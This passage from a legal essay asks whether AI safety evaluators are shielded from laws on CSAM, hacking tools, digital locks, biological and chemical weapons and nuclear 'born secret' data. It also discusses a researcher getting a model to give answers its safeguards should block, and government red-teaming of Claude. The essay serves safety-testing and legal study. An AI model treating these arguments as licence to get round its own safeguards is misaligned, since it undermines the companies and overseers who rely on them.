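The New Hampshire Supreme Court defined the harm more narrowly in 2008. It threw out a ban on possessing morphed images because the state's law was concerned with harm to children from live sexual performances, and a morphed image involves no such performance. Sutton distinguished that case because Congress had also set out to protect children's privacy and reputation. What counts as harm depends partly on what the legislature was trying to prevent, so a court has to work that out before it can say whether a test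 is harmless.

### The expert who should have known better

Boland filed for bankruptcy in 2016. Bankruptcy cancels many debts, but not those that arise from a "willful and malicious injury". The ABA Journal's *Lawyer who created digital child porn as expert witness owes $300K* reports that the bankruptcy judge cancelled Boland's debt because there was no evidence that Boland intended to harm the girls.

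Two higher courts disagreed. McKeague held in 2020 that an injury is wilful if the person is substantially certain it will follow, whether or not he wants it to. A bank robber may care only about getting rich, but he knows that the robbery will injure somebody. Since the law presumes that such pictures injure the children in them, the remaining question was whether Boland had known that the girls were real. He had testified that nobody could say whether a picture was "51 percent likely" to show an actual minor. McKeague called this "pure metaphysics" and ruled that Boland still owed the debt.

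Boland's professional standing hurt his case. McKeague mentioned his legal training, his expertise in image manipulation and his website's statement that victims could recover $150,000 per incident. The panel that heard the first bankruptcy appeal wrote that Boland "of all individuals" had understood what he was doing. A specialist in child-safety testing should expect the same treatment if she claims not to have known what her prompts were likely to produce.

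An evaluator may have a defence that Boland lacked. He started from photographs of real girls, but an evaluator who prompts an image model usually doesn't know whether the face it produces is a real person's. If a ban requires her to know that the child is real, that uncertainty could be a defence, at least until she learns that the model is copying faces from its training data.

### The reporter who traded images

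Larry Matthews, an award-winning freelance journalist in Maryland, went to prison for sending and receiving child pornography. According to Judge Diana Motz's opinion in *United States v. Matthews* (2000), he admitted doing so over the internet but said it was only to research a news story, and he argued that the First Amendment's protection of the press gave him a defence.

According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which filed a brief in the case, Matthews argued that he traded images to build relationships with traffickers and learn how they worked. His story was partly about how well the authorities were policing the trade, so he said he couldn't rely only on information from the agencies he was investigating. An evaluator who distrusts a company's own safety figures has the same reason for wanting to run the test herself.

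The trial judge, Williams, was not persuaded. He suggested that Matthews could have counted prosecutions, read trial records or sat in on trials. He thought that anything Matthews might have learned by breaking the law was "insignificant" beside the government's interest in preventing the exploitation of children.

Williams also barred Matthews from raising the First Amendment defence at trial. Matthews then pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and one of transporting the images, but kept his right to appeal. The appeals court upheld the ruling and his 18-month sentence (Reporters Committee, *Judge's disallowance of journalist's First Amendment defense upheld*, 2000), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

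Matthews asked for a constitutional defence rather than an implied exemption, so his case doesn't settle how a court should read a silent statute. AJR's *The Press & the Law*, a journalism magazine column, noted that the statute in his case makes no exception for writers, researchers, physicians or journalists, and doubted that even solid proof of his purpose would have saved him. Many people caught with such material could claim to be doing research, and a court that accepted the excuse would need some way to check it.

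### The fish and the unfinished dam

In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency, sought an exception to the Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Act required federal agencies to ensure that their actions did not destroy the habitat of endangered species. The agency had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when it emerged that filling the reservoir would destroy the habitat of the snail darter, a fish listed as endangered.

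The trial court refused to stop the Tellico dam. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of the case, it reasoned that a court should not apply a law passed long after the project began so as to produce "an unreasonable result". An evaluator would like a judge to reason the same way. But the appeals court ordered a halt until Congress exempted the dam or protecting the fish no longer required stopping it, and the Supreme Court agreed. According to ELR's *Tennessee Valley Auth. v. Hill* (1978), a digest of the ruling, the Court found that Congress had meant the duty to cover projects already under way and to take priority over the agencies' primary missions. The Act contained no exception that would apply to the dam.

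Congress responded within months, amending the Act in 1978 to let a committee of cabinet-level officials grant exemptions case by case. The committee voted unanimously against exempting Tellico. The dam's supporters then went back to Congress, where Senator Howard Baker and other Tennessee lawmakers secured a law exempting the dam by name, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Supreme Court Protects the Snail Darter*. Biologists moved the fish elsewhere, and it survived.

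Judges who refuse to add an exception often say that the legislature can add one instead, and here it did so twice. That may not reassure evaluators, because the dam had a senator's support and few red-teamers have that kind of backing. Once a legislature has set up an exemption procedure, a court also has a good *expressio unius* reason not to create exemptions outside it. An evaluator who never applied, or who applied and was refused, would probably have a weaker case than one working under a law with no procedure at all.

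### How an evaluator compares

Whether a law lists exceptions is a poor guide to who wins. The church in *Holy Trinity* won despite such a list, while Kirby won and the innkeeper lost under laws with the same wording and no exceptions. Judges seem to use lists mostly to support a conclusion they have other reasons to reach. Still, many judges now distrust *Holy Trinity*, so an evaluator should assume that a detailed set of defences will count against her.

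Official status does not guarantee an exception. The Tennessee Valley Authority was a federal agency and the agents in *Nardone* were federal officers, yet both lost. Kirby, who won, had a warrant ordering the arrest that delayed the mail. Boland thought he had similar authority, but the judge's order never mentioned the forbidden act. A test plan would therefore help an evaluator most if someone with legal authority issued it and explicitly directed her to try to produce the banned output. Her employer's approval would help much less, because a company, like Boland's clients, has no power to authorise a crime.

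Harm to an identifiable victim better explains the results. Boland's pictures injured two girls and the wiretaps in *Nardone* invaded people's privacy, but hiring an English clergyman to work in New York harmed nobody. *Bond* is an exception, since Bond burned her victim's thumb, but she won because of the presumption about local crime. An evaluator's position therefore depends on the test. If she uses a real child's photograph, she is in Boland's position. If she asks a language model about toxins and keeps the answers secure, she has injured nobody, though a prosecutor could argue that the ban exists to stop such answers from being written down at all. Pictures of wholly invented children fall somewhere between, and much depends on whether the legislature wanted to protect particular children or to suppress the material altogether.

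The existence of a lawful alternative is probably the hardest point for an evaluator to overcome. It counted against Boland in both of his damages appeals, and against Matthews when the judge barred his defence. The courts also set a low standard for what counts as an alternative. Boland argued that pictures without identifiable children were less persuasive, and cited his record of successful defences as proof. Polster answered that Boland could have used adults or computer-generated children. On that approach, it isn't enough for an evaluator to say that lawful substitutes give less precise measurements.

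But Boland was illustrating a general fact about image editing, and any convincing fake would have served that purpose. An evaluator is studying a particular model, and lawful substitutes can't show how often its refusals fail. None of these courts had to consider a professional who could answer her question only by doing what the law forbids. An evaluator making that argument would need records showing that she ran lawful tests first and what they failed to answer, and she would have to explain why someone needed the answer before the model's release.

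## How have courts read bans on hacking tools and on breaking digital locks?

Computer-security testers faced a problem like the AI evaluator's long before generative AI. To find out whether an attacker could get into a company's network, a tester needs much the same software as the attacker. Germany banned some of that software in 2007, and the United States had already banned tools for breaking the digital locks on films and programs. Courts that applied these bans to people with honest purposes seldom created an exemption for them, and mostly focused on what the legislature had banned.

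### The German ban on hacking tools

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who prepares certain computer offences by making, obtaining, selling or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. Those offences include overcoming a security barrier to reach data meant for someone else, and intercepting private transmissions. The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison. The section has no exception for security testers.

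The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, thought the bill very broad and asked whether it protected people who use hacking tools in good faith to check their systems. The federal government kept its wording. It replied that testers were safe because the ban covered only programs with a criminal purpose, and only people who were preparing a crime. Stuckenberg, in *Stellungnahme*, an expert statement to parliament on the bill, warned that even harmless everyday programs can be used for computer crime, so a program must not be banned merely because it could be used that way.

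In *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, considered complaints from three people. One managed a firm that ran penetration tests, in which staff try to break into a client's network with the client's agreement. Another was a computer science professor in Berlin who gave his students security-analysis tools and had heard that some misused them. The third was a Linux user who feared that merely installing nmap, a common network-analysis program, made him a criminal.

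The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that nobody can assign a program one clear purpose, because its purpose depends on the situation in which someone uses it. A professional society of computer scientists made the same point and added that security work requires attack programs.

### Why the testers fell outside the ban

The court distinguished what a program can do from what it is for. It consulted several dictionaries and concluded that a purpose is something a person intends. Other parts of the Code, such as the section on counterfeiting equipment, refer to things *suitable* for a crime, so "purpose" in section 202c had to mean something narrower. The government's statements about the bill supported this reading.

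The court read section 202c to cover a program only if someone developed or modified it intending it to be used for computer crime, and only if that intention shows outwardly. The program's design might show it, as might marketing plainly aimed at illegal use. Dual-use tools, which serve both protective and harmful ends, are therefore outside the ban. The court added that reading the section to cover any program suitable for computer crime would violate the German constitution, which forbids punishing people for conduct that the words of a criminal law do not cover. This constitutional limit is firmer than the American rule of lenity, which courts apply only as a last resort.

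This decided the cases of the professor and the Linux user, who had shown only that their programs *could* be used for crime. The penetration tester's case was harder because his firm also collected malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums, and the people who wrote them probably did intend them for crime.

In the tester's case, the court considered intent. Most German commentators thought a person had the required intent if he expected someone to commit a computer crime with the program and accepted that outcome. But breaking into a network with its owner's agreement isn't "unauthorised", so neither doing it nor preparing to do it falls under the ban on preparing a computer crime. The tester could therefore obtain malicious programs and share them within his firm, even if other visitors to the same forums probably had criminal intentions.

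The country's constitutional court declined to take up the complaints because none of the three faced a real risk of punishment on these facts. They still got most of what they wanted, a ruling that the section did not cover the work they had described. The court also suggested that the tester could reduce any remaining risk by documenting his procedures and his clients' approval.

Someone who gives a malicious program to people he has no reason to trust may still commit the offence if he expects them to misuse it and accepts that. The court thought this intention would be easy to infer if he posted the program freely on the internet. An evaluator who shares an altered model with two colleagues is therefore in a much better legal position than one who publishes it for anyone to download.

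### What the owner's consent can excuse

An AI evaluator could use the court's point about purpose. A tool ban worded like section 202c would probably cover an app that its maker advertises for undressing people in photographs, but not a general-purpose image model.

The point about the mental element is harder to apply to AI evaluators, because the penetration tester won on the ground that his client had consented. If an evaluator retrains an image model to see whether it will produce CSAM, no client's consent can make the resulting picture lawful. She is preparing to do what the law forbids, and her retrained copy is a program modified for that use. Her protective motive doesn't change this any more than Boland's did.

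Consent could still protect the evaluator under other bans, such as one on non-consensual intimate material. If an adult volunteer lets her use the volunteer's photograph to test whether an app will undress the person in it, the test may produce no forbidden image. The evaluator is then much like the penetration tester, at least under a ban on images. A ban on the app itself could still make it illegal for her to possess or adapt it.

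### Authorised testing in the Budapest Convention

The German court found support in the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on computer crime, which section 202c was meant to carry out. Article 6 requires countries to criminalise making, selling or obtaining programs designed "primarily" for computer offences, when someone does so intentionally, without right, and intending the program to be used for such an offence. The Council's explanatory report describes "primarily" as a reasonable compromise that will usually exclude dual-use devices.

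Under Article 6(2), the article does not impose liability where a person's purpose is not to commit an offence, as in the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. This express exception partly repeats the requirement of criminal intention in the preceding paragraph, and it is mainly useful as a guide to interpretation. Germany did not copy it into section 202c, but the Bundesverfassungsgericht cited it to confirm that testers were outside the section. A national law with no exception for testers may implement a treaty that has one, so an evaluator's lawyer should check for such a treaty.

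The paragraph would be little help to a researcher who tests a company's system uninvited, because it concerns the possession and supply of tools. The Convention covers unauthorised entry in a separate article, and someone who lawfully obtains a tool still needs permission to use it on somebody else's computer.

### The garage door and the digital lock

American courts have disagreed about whether to limit a ban in a similar way. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) forbids people to "circumvent", or get around, a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also forbids trafficking in tools for getting around either these measures or those that protect a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to prevent copying. The Act has express exceptions, including for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. The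 dispute is about people who fit none of these exceptions and have not infringed anyone's copyright.

In an early appeal, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit read the ban broadly. Film studios had sued to stop people from posting code online that unlocked encrypted films. The court rejected the defendants' main argument, that the Act violated the First Amendment. It also considered the Act's definition of circumvention, which covers only acts done "without the authority of the copyright owner". The court read this as excusing only people whom the owner has allowed to break the lock, not everyone allowed to see the work. By the same reasoning, a company that lets a researcher use its model has not necessarily let her defeat the model's protections.

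Three years later another appeals court reached the opposite result in a case about garage door openers, described in *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* (Jeweler, 2004), a report for Congress. Chamberlain sold openers that kept changing their radio signal so that thieves could not record and reuse it. Skylink sold a universal remote control that worked on them anyway. Chamberlain argued that the changing signal was a lock on the copyrighted software inside the opener, and that Skylink was therefore trafficking in a tool for breaking it. Chamberlain did not claim that Skylink or any homeowner had infringed its copyright.

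In *The Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Techs* (2004), the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink because its garage-door remote enabled only uses that copyright law allows. A homeowner who buys an opener may use the software in it to open her own garage. The court held that section 1201 forbids only access that has a reasonable relationship to the rights that copyright law protects. Anyone suing over a lock-breaking tool must therefore show that the tool infringes copyright or makes infringement easier. This requirement does not appear explicitly in the text of the ban on trafficking in access tools.

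The court's reasons included a version of the absurdity doctrine. If Chamberlain was right, any manufacturer could put one copyrighted sentence into a product, trivially encrypt it, and stop customers from using competitors' parts. Someone who switched off a burglar alarm to enter a house with copyrighted material inside might also break the Act. The court thought giving copyright owners such unlimited control would border "on the irrational". The Act's text also gave the court some support, because section 1201 states that it does not affect defences to copyright infringement, including fair use.

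*Chamberlain* comes closer than the German decision to an implied exemption, because the court added a condition to the ban to protect harmless conduct. But the condition depends on copyright infringement, not on the user's profession or good intentions. A safety researcher who copied protected material for a worthy reason would still need fair use or another defence.

### The bot that played World of Warcraft

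The Ninth Circuit refused to add the condition in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Michael Donnelly had written Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard, the game's maker, introduced software called Warden to detect such programs and disconnect their users. Donnelly altered Glider to avoid detection, and his company, MDY, sold about 120,000 licences.

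The Ninth Circuit found that Glider's users did not infringe Blizzard's copyright. They had broken the ban on bots in the terms of use, but that was only a breach of contract. Under *Chamberlain*, the lack of infringement should also have defeated the claim about Warden. The court still held MDY liable for trafficking in a tool to get around Warden.

Its reasons came mainly from the text. The ban on tools that defeat copy protection mentions "a right of a copyright owner", while the ban on tools that defeat access controls mentions only access to a protected work. The Act also gives decryption as an example of circumvention, and someone can decrypt a film to watch it without making an infringing copy. Finally, Congress had told the Library of Congress to grant three-year exemptions from the ban on breaking access controls to people whose non-infringing uses would suffer. Those people would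 not need exemptions if the ban had never covered them.

A procedure for granting express exemptions makes an implied one harder to justify, as with the committee that Congress created after the Tellico Dam case. The court thought the concerns in *Chamberlain* about absurd results were overstated, and said that even if they were valid, Congress or the Library could address them. AI researchers have tried that procedure, and the Copyright Office ruled on their request in 2024. Even a successful request has a limited effect, because the Library can excuse someone who breaks an access control but not someone who traffics in tools for breaking it.

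*MDY* reads the statute's text better, and its point about the exemption procedure is hard to answer. But *Chamberlain* had the more sympathetic defendant, which makes the different results easier to understand. Skylink's customers were opening their own garages, while Donnelly had written in an email that he wanted to make it "bad business" for Blizzard to keep looking for Glider. A researcher who finds a flaw and reports it would be asking the court to excuse much less than Donnelly did. Neither court decided whether fair use could be a defence under section 1201, so she might be able to argue it even in the Ninth Circuit.

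She could also argue that there was no effective lock to break, since judges who won't add a condition to a ban may still read its existing words strictly. In a dispute over printer cartridges, which Jeweler also describes, the Sixth Circuit held that a printer maker's security check did not "control access" to software that any buyer could read straight from the printer's memory. The Ninth Circuit accepted this reasoning for part of the game. Players already had the game's code, pictures and sounds on their own disks, so Warden did not control access to those. It controlled access only to the live experience of playing online, and MDY was liable only for that part.

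### When breaking the rules is not breaking in

The Supreme Court took the definitional approach to the federal computer-crime statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It ruled for a police officer because he was entitled to look in the part of the database he searched, whatever his reason.

The officer did not need an exemption for good motives, and could hardly have claimed one given his own. The same reading helps a researcher who is entitled to use a system but breaks a rule about what she may use it for. She doesn't have to persuade a court that she is a real researcher or that her research is valuable, so the court avoids the problem of checking claims like Matthews's.

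It also means her good purpose won't help her if she enters a part of the system that is closed to her. She would then need some other protection, such as the Justice Department's 2022 policy against prosecuting people for good-faith security research.

### An outsider who works around a model's safeguards

Suppose a researcher has an ordinary paid account with an AI company whose terms forbid safety testing. She gets the model to give an answer its safeguards should have blocked, and reports the failure to the company.

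Under *Van Buren*, she has a good argument that she did not exceed her authorised access, because she was entitled to use the model and the company objects to how she used it. A prosecutor might reply that the safeguard was a closed gate. The comparison is imperfect, because a model's refusal usually means that new text is not written, while the police database held existing records. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger if she obtained stored information that the company had kept from her, such as another customer's conversations, or if she came back under another name after the company closed her account.

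German law might lead to a similar distinction. The offence of spying on data covers only data that were not meant for the person who obtained them and were specially protected against unauthorised access. An answer the model writes for the researcher does not easily fit that description, but another customer's files do. The 2009 decision would not excuse her for taking those files, because it concerned a tester who had the owner's consent.

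Under Section 1201, the company would have to identify a copyrighted work that the safeguard protects. The model's new answer may not be one, so the company might point to its software or the service as a whole instead. If its monitoring system automatically detects and disconnects testers, the company could compare it to Warden, because the Ninth Circuit accepted that a measure can control access by checking users after they connect and then disconnecting them. The company would still have to show that a court should treat a conversation with a model like the live experience of a video game. In a court that follows *Chamberlain*, the researcher could also argue that she did not infringe any copyright.

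Publishing her method as a ready-made tool would increase her legal risk under both US and German law. Section 1201 bans trafficking in circumvention tools separately from circumvention itself, and the German court was most concerned about programs reaching people nobody could vouch for. Reporting the method privately to the company would carry much less risk.

She may still have broken her contract, but the Ninth Circuit noted that contract damages generally cover only the other side's actual loss, while a copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 for each work infringed.

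None of these arguments would help her under an output ban if the answer was an illegal image.

### A narrower offence or a new defence?

Security firms and universities remained uncertain after the German decision, according to a draft amendment to a commission report in the Bundestag (2013). The amendment accepted that dual-use programs were outside section 202c, but recommended a review of how the separate offence of spying on data affected people who look for security flaws, and clearer wording if necessary. The constitutional court had dealt with testers' tools and with tests that a client had approved, so researchers who look for flaws without an invitation still had reason to worry about the offence of spying on data.

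Guinchard (2022) argues that legislatures should give such researchers a public interest defence to computer crimes. In her view, asking whether access was authorised obscures the more important question of whether the research was necessary and proportionate. She thinks criminal law handles that question better through defences than through the definitions of offences.

That criticism applies to most of the decisions here. Under *Van Buren*, a careful researcher without an account is not safe, though a careless one may be if she has an account. A public interest defence would let a court compare what each researcher did, why she needed to do it and how much harm she risked. It could also extend to tests that nobody can consent to, which the German reasoning doesn't cover. But a researcher whose conduct falls outside the offence can tell the police that she has committed no crime, while one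 who relies on a broad defence may have to wait for a court to decide whether her work was necessary. For a small research group without a legal budget, a narrower offence may be more useful, even if it protects fewer kinds of research.

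## Do the bans on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons allow defensive testing?

A legislature can also protect testers by making a person's purpose part of the ban. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons do this, because scientists can't easily test a vaccine or a gas mask without a small amount of the agent it protects against. American law on nuclear weapons information leaves much less room for such testing, and at least one AI company has responded by letting government specialists run the tests.

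### What the two treaties permit

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA). The first paragraph of Article I, which the National Academies reproduce, forbids countries to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify the type and quantity. The second paragraph forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed" for the hostile use of such agents.

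A government laboratory that keeps a small sample of a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine therefore complies with the first paragraph. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes this part of the ban as not absolute. The second paragraph doesn't mention protective purposes, an omission that later caused a lot of trouble.

Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment* explains that a definition based on purpose keeps the treaty from becoming outdated as technology changes. The definition also leaves open which dangerous agents a country may keep to assess a threat, and in what quantities.

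The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar definition. Article II, published by the OPCW, which administers the treaty, exempts toxic chemicals intended for permitted purposes, as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. These include research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. A separate clause covers munitions "specifically designed" to cause harm with these chemicals, and it has no exception for purpose.

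The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets limits on the chemicals in Schedule 1, the most strictly controlled list. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total. Where it may make them depends on the purpose.

| Place | Permitted purposes | Limit | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single small-scale facility | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | The national total of one tonne | Government approval, declarations, inspections |
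| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Government approval, declarations, inspections |
| Other facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Government approval, declarations, inspections |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each | No declarations or inspections under the annex |

A chemist studying a medicine can make a few grams without any international paperwork, but she can't use that allowance to test a gas mask. The annex doesn't explain why, but protective work probably gets closer scrutiny because it looks the most like weapons work.

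A legislature could borrow parts of this scheme for AI. It could let evaluators keep dangerous versions of a model at an approved site if they declare them every year and admit inspectors. A cap on quantity would help less, because someone who steals one copy of a model can make many more.

### Two American laws for one danger

The treaties bind governments, so each country needs its own laws to punish individuals. Prosecutors in *Bond* used the American law on chemical weapons. For biological weapons, Congress has written two very different bans.

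Under Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, whether someone may possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system depends on their purpose. Anyone who possesses one "for use as a weapon" can go to prison for life. The section, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, defines that phrase to include possession for anything other than "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purposes". A lesser offence covers people who knowingly possess a type or quantity of these materials that such a purpose doesn't reasonably justify. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* gives the maximum sentence for this offence as ten years.

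A researcher who keeps a reasonable amount of a toxin to test a detector has not broken section 175, so she doesn't need an exemption from it. She could still lose her sample, because section 176 lets the Attorney General ask for a warrant to seize material that has no *apparent* justification. In an emergency, officials can seize and destroy it without a warrant. She then has a defence if she can show that her purpose was protective and that the type and quantity were reasonable for it. Her purpose helps her most when outsiders can see it, which is another reason to write a test plan before starting.

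Section 175c, which Congress added in 2004, forbids anyone to knowingly make, acquire, transfer, possess or use the smallpox virus, whatever the reason. The only exception is for conduct by the Secretary of Health and Human Services or under the Secretary's authority. The minimum sentence is 25 years, even for an attempt.

Congress also explained why it left so little room, declaring in a finding printed with section 175c in the U.S. Code that there is "no legitimate reason for a private individual or company, absent explicit government authorization" to have the virus. This makes it almost impossible to argue for an implied exemption for private testers, because Congress considered private users and required them to get permission.

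Even so, the scope of a strict ban can be unclear. Section 175c covers viruses that can cause human smallpox and "any derivative" of one smallpox strain that shares more than 85 percent of that strain's gene sequence. Scientists work with several related viruses, including vaccinia, which is used in smallpox vaccine. The health department's lawyers asked the Justice Department whether the ban covered those relatives. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum Opinion for the Acting General Counsel* (2008) concluded that the ban did not cover other naturally occurring viruses of the same family. Researchers got this written answer before anyone faced a charge, but it only clarified which viruses are banned and created no exception for people who handle them.

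Section 175 suits materials that many people need for legitimate work, while section 175c suits a material that almost nobody needs. A ban on AI models that can help design toxins would not clearly fit either approach, because many drug researchers might want such a model, but one stolen copy could do lasting harm.

### Three secret projects

On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that had copied the steps an enemy might take to build a biological weapon. These projects are the closest precedent for evaluators building a dangerous version of an AI model to find out what it can do.

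The CIA ran the first, Clear Vision. Brugger reports in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that the agency feared someone was selling a Soviet-designed biological bomb. It tried to buy one, failed, and built a model to see how well the bomb spread its contents. Battelle, a research contractor, tested small bombs filled with harmless substitutes. Intelligence officials told the *Times* that the model lacked a fuse and other parts of a working weapon.

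In Project Bacchus, a Defense Department agency built a small production plant in Nevada from equipment that anyone could buy, to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The plant made about two pounds of harmless bacteria, according to Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*.

Project Jefferson involved a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified. The Defense Department wanted to know whether its vaccine worked against the strain. It had asked Russia for a sample but hadn't received one, so it looked into making its own. Enemark writes that the project reproduced the strain. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), spokeswoman Victoria Clarke denied this but said the department planned to go ahead once legal reviews and briefings to Congress were complete. Tucker, writing three years later, also calls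 the project a plan.

### What the government and its critics argued

Clarke argued that the treaty allows work that is "purely defensive in nature", including using limited quantities of a known agent to study how to protect people against it. The White House took the same position.

This argument works fairly well for Jefferson. The first paragraph of Article I depends on purpose and quantity, and the plan was to make a gram or less of a strain that another country had reportedly already made. However, Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) quotes Alexander Gorbovsky, a senior Russian official who thought the treaty allowed work on vaccines but not a new strain of anthrax. Enemark thinks the US government's reading is probably fairer, though he remains uneasy about any military effort to make a germ that defeats a vaccine.

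Clear Vision is harder to defend because it involved a means of delivery. The critics pointed out that the second paragraph bans devices "designed" for hostile use and makes no allowance for a peaceful purpose. Enemark gives the example of a man who stirs paint with a rifle, which is a peaceful use of a device still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who had led the American negotiators, gave a practical reason for the stricter wording. If defence could justify a delivery device, any country could build all the parts of a biological weapon and call them defensive.

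Government lawyers had disagreed about this before the tests. Some thought the experiments were lawful as long as nobody had an offensive aim. Other officials replied that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb".

The critics seem to have had the better reading on Clear Vision. The government might have answered that a bomb with no fuse and a harmless filling was designed for a wind tunnel. But according to the ICRC, the United States had once argued for a broader reading of the second paragraph, one that includes items whose design shows they were meant to be *capable* of the forbidden use. A model that copies how a real bomb scatters germs comes close to that description, even without a fuse.

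In American law, Section 175 allows delivery systems for protective purposes, which the treaty does not clearly do. Enemark suggests that this difference led officials to believe, perhaps wrongly, that Clear Vision was legitimate. Unlike Germany's ban on hacking tools, the American law permits more than the treaty it implements, so a tester could obey the statute while the government violated the treaty.

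Earlier official guidance did not settle the matter either. A 1969 White House memorandum allowed research into offensive aspects of biological agents if it was "necessary to determine what defensive measures are required". A 1975 memorandum allowed "vulnerability studies" and work on equipment such as masks and detectors. Tucker argues that the secret projects clearly went beyond the 1975 memorandum, because it did not authorise anyone to create new germs or ways of delivering them. This argument treats whatever the memorandum left out as forbidden (*expressio unius*), and it is not especially strong, because the memorandum introduced its examples with the word "including". Stronger evidence comes from 1989, when the commander of the Army's infectious-disease institute told a Senate committee that the treaty prohibited research to make microbes more virulent or easier to spread.

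### Why nobody ruled on the dispute

No court or international body ever decided who was right. Paxton and Yassif note that the Biological Weapons Convention has no system for monitoring or enforcement. Countries had spent six years negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and inspections, but the United States rejected it weeks before the *Times* story. Clarke denied that the rejection was connected to the secret projects, but Tucker writes that the administration worried about inspectors learning of classified threat research.

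Other governments were reluctant to challenge the United States. European governments said nothing in public. One European official told Brugger that the United States would have been the first to object if another country had done the same work, and that Western governments would raise the point privately. Leonard thought that arguable breaches of a treaty rarely become big issues unless some country takes them up "for rather extraneous reasons". The attacks of 11 September came a week after the story appeared, and then someone posted letters containing anthrax. A domestic case was no more likely, because violating section 175 is a federal crime and the prosecutors who could have brought charges worked for the government that had run the projects.

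An evaluator therefore can't cite the episode as a ruling that building a banned thing is lawful if the purpose is defensive. It is evidence of what one government was willing to do when it judged its own compliance. According to Tucker, each American agency reviewed its own compliance with the treaty, and the Defense Department's review group did not answer to the State Department, which has the lead role in interpreting such treaties. The United States had also left the projects out of the yearly declarations that treaty members make to build confidence in each other.

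Some countries brought in more outsiders to review projects. *BWC compliance review report* (2019) describes an Australian defence-research programme in which a committee drawn from several agencies considered projects and could trigger a formal review across departments. An AI company that approves its own most dangerous tests is closer to the American arrangement. Even honest lawyers at such a company may feel pressure to find a way for the work to go ahead.

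Tucker also thinks some of this research was unwise even where it was legal. Scientists who invent a new germ to prepare for an attack may guess wrongly about what an enemy would build, and an insider could smuggle the germ out in a small vial. By June 2004 more than 11,000 people in the United States had permission to work with the most dangerous agents. Other countries might also see the research as preparation for war and start their own. Defenders of the research reply that waiting until an attack reveals a weakness would be worse. Tucker would still allow tests on modified germs that another country has already developed, if the president specifically authorised the tests.

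That condition would apply quite well to AI. An evaluator who copies an altered model that criminals are already sharing adds little danger and learns how serious an existing threat is. If she makes a model more dangerous than any yet produced, she may learn more, but she also creates a new threat.

### Secrets that nobody has to classify

Nuclear weapons raise a different problem for evaluators, because American law restricts the information itself. A document normally becomes secret only when the government decides to classify it. But under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person worked it out alone from public sources. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

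Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, argue that this could apply to the output of an AI model. They rely on *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case about a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the explanation together from interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had disclosed together before, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. A language model also combines scattered public facts, and can do so far faster than Morland did.

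If an evaluator without a security clearance asks a model how to design a nuclear weapon and the answer is right, she may have received restricted data, and she might communicate it when she reports to her client. A wrong answer creates no legal problem, but she has no good way of telling whether the answer is right, because the people who could check it are not free to discuss it with her.

Under the Act, a person commits the offence only if she intends to injure the United States or has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to do so. An evaluator who keeps the answers secure and shows them to nobody else has a good argument that she had no such reason. But Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case seemed to assume that the publisher had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article could be harmful. They add that AI companies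 have publicly warned that their models might help people build such weapons, which would make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" that a court would hold a model liable for producing restricted data. That seems too confident. The *Progressive* ruling was one judge's preliminary order, doesn't bind other courts, and concerned a magazine that wanted to publish to the world. An evaluator who wants to keep an answer secret is in a much stronger legal position. Still, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is "about to" violate the Act, so the government could halt her project without first convicting her.

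Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone can download a model's weights and someone can extract the secret from them, the weights themselves may be born secret. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and can filter its answers, perhaps only the answers are born secret. No court has decided this. If Zhang and Henderson are right about the weights, an evaluator might break the law by giving a colleague a copy of a model, even if neither of them has asked it anything.

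A state legislature probably couldn't solve the problem. Zhang and Henderson think federal law may leave the states no authority over nuclear information. An evaluator with a state safe harbour could then be in the same position as Boland under Ohio's exception, protected from state prosecutors but not federal ones.

### Letting the government ask the questions

Federal specialists have done this testing for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year. Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading AI model had been used in a top secret environment.

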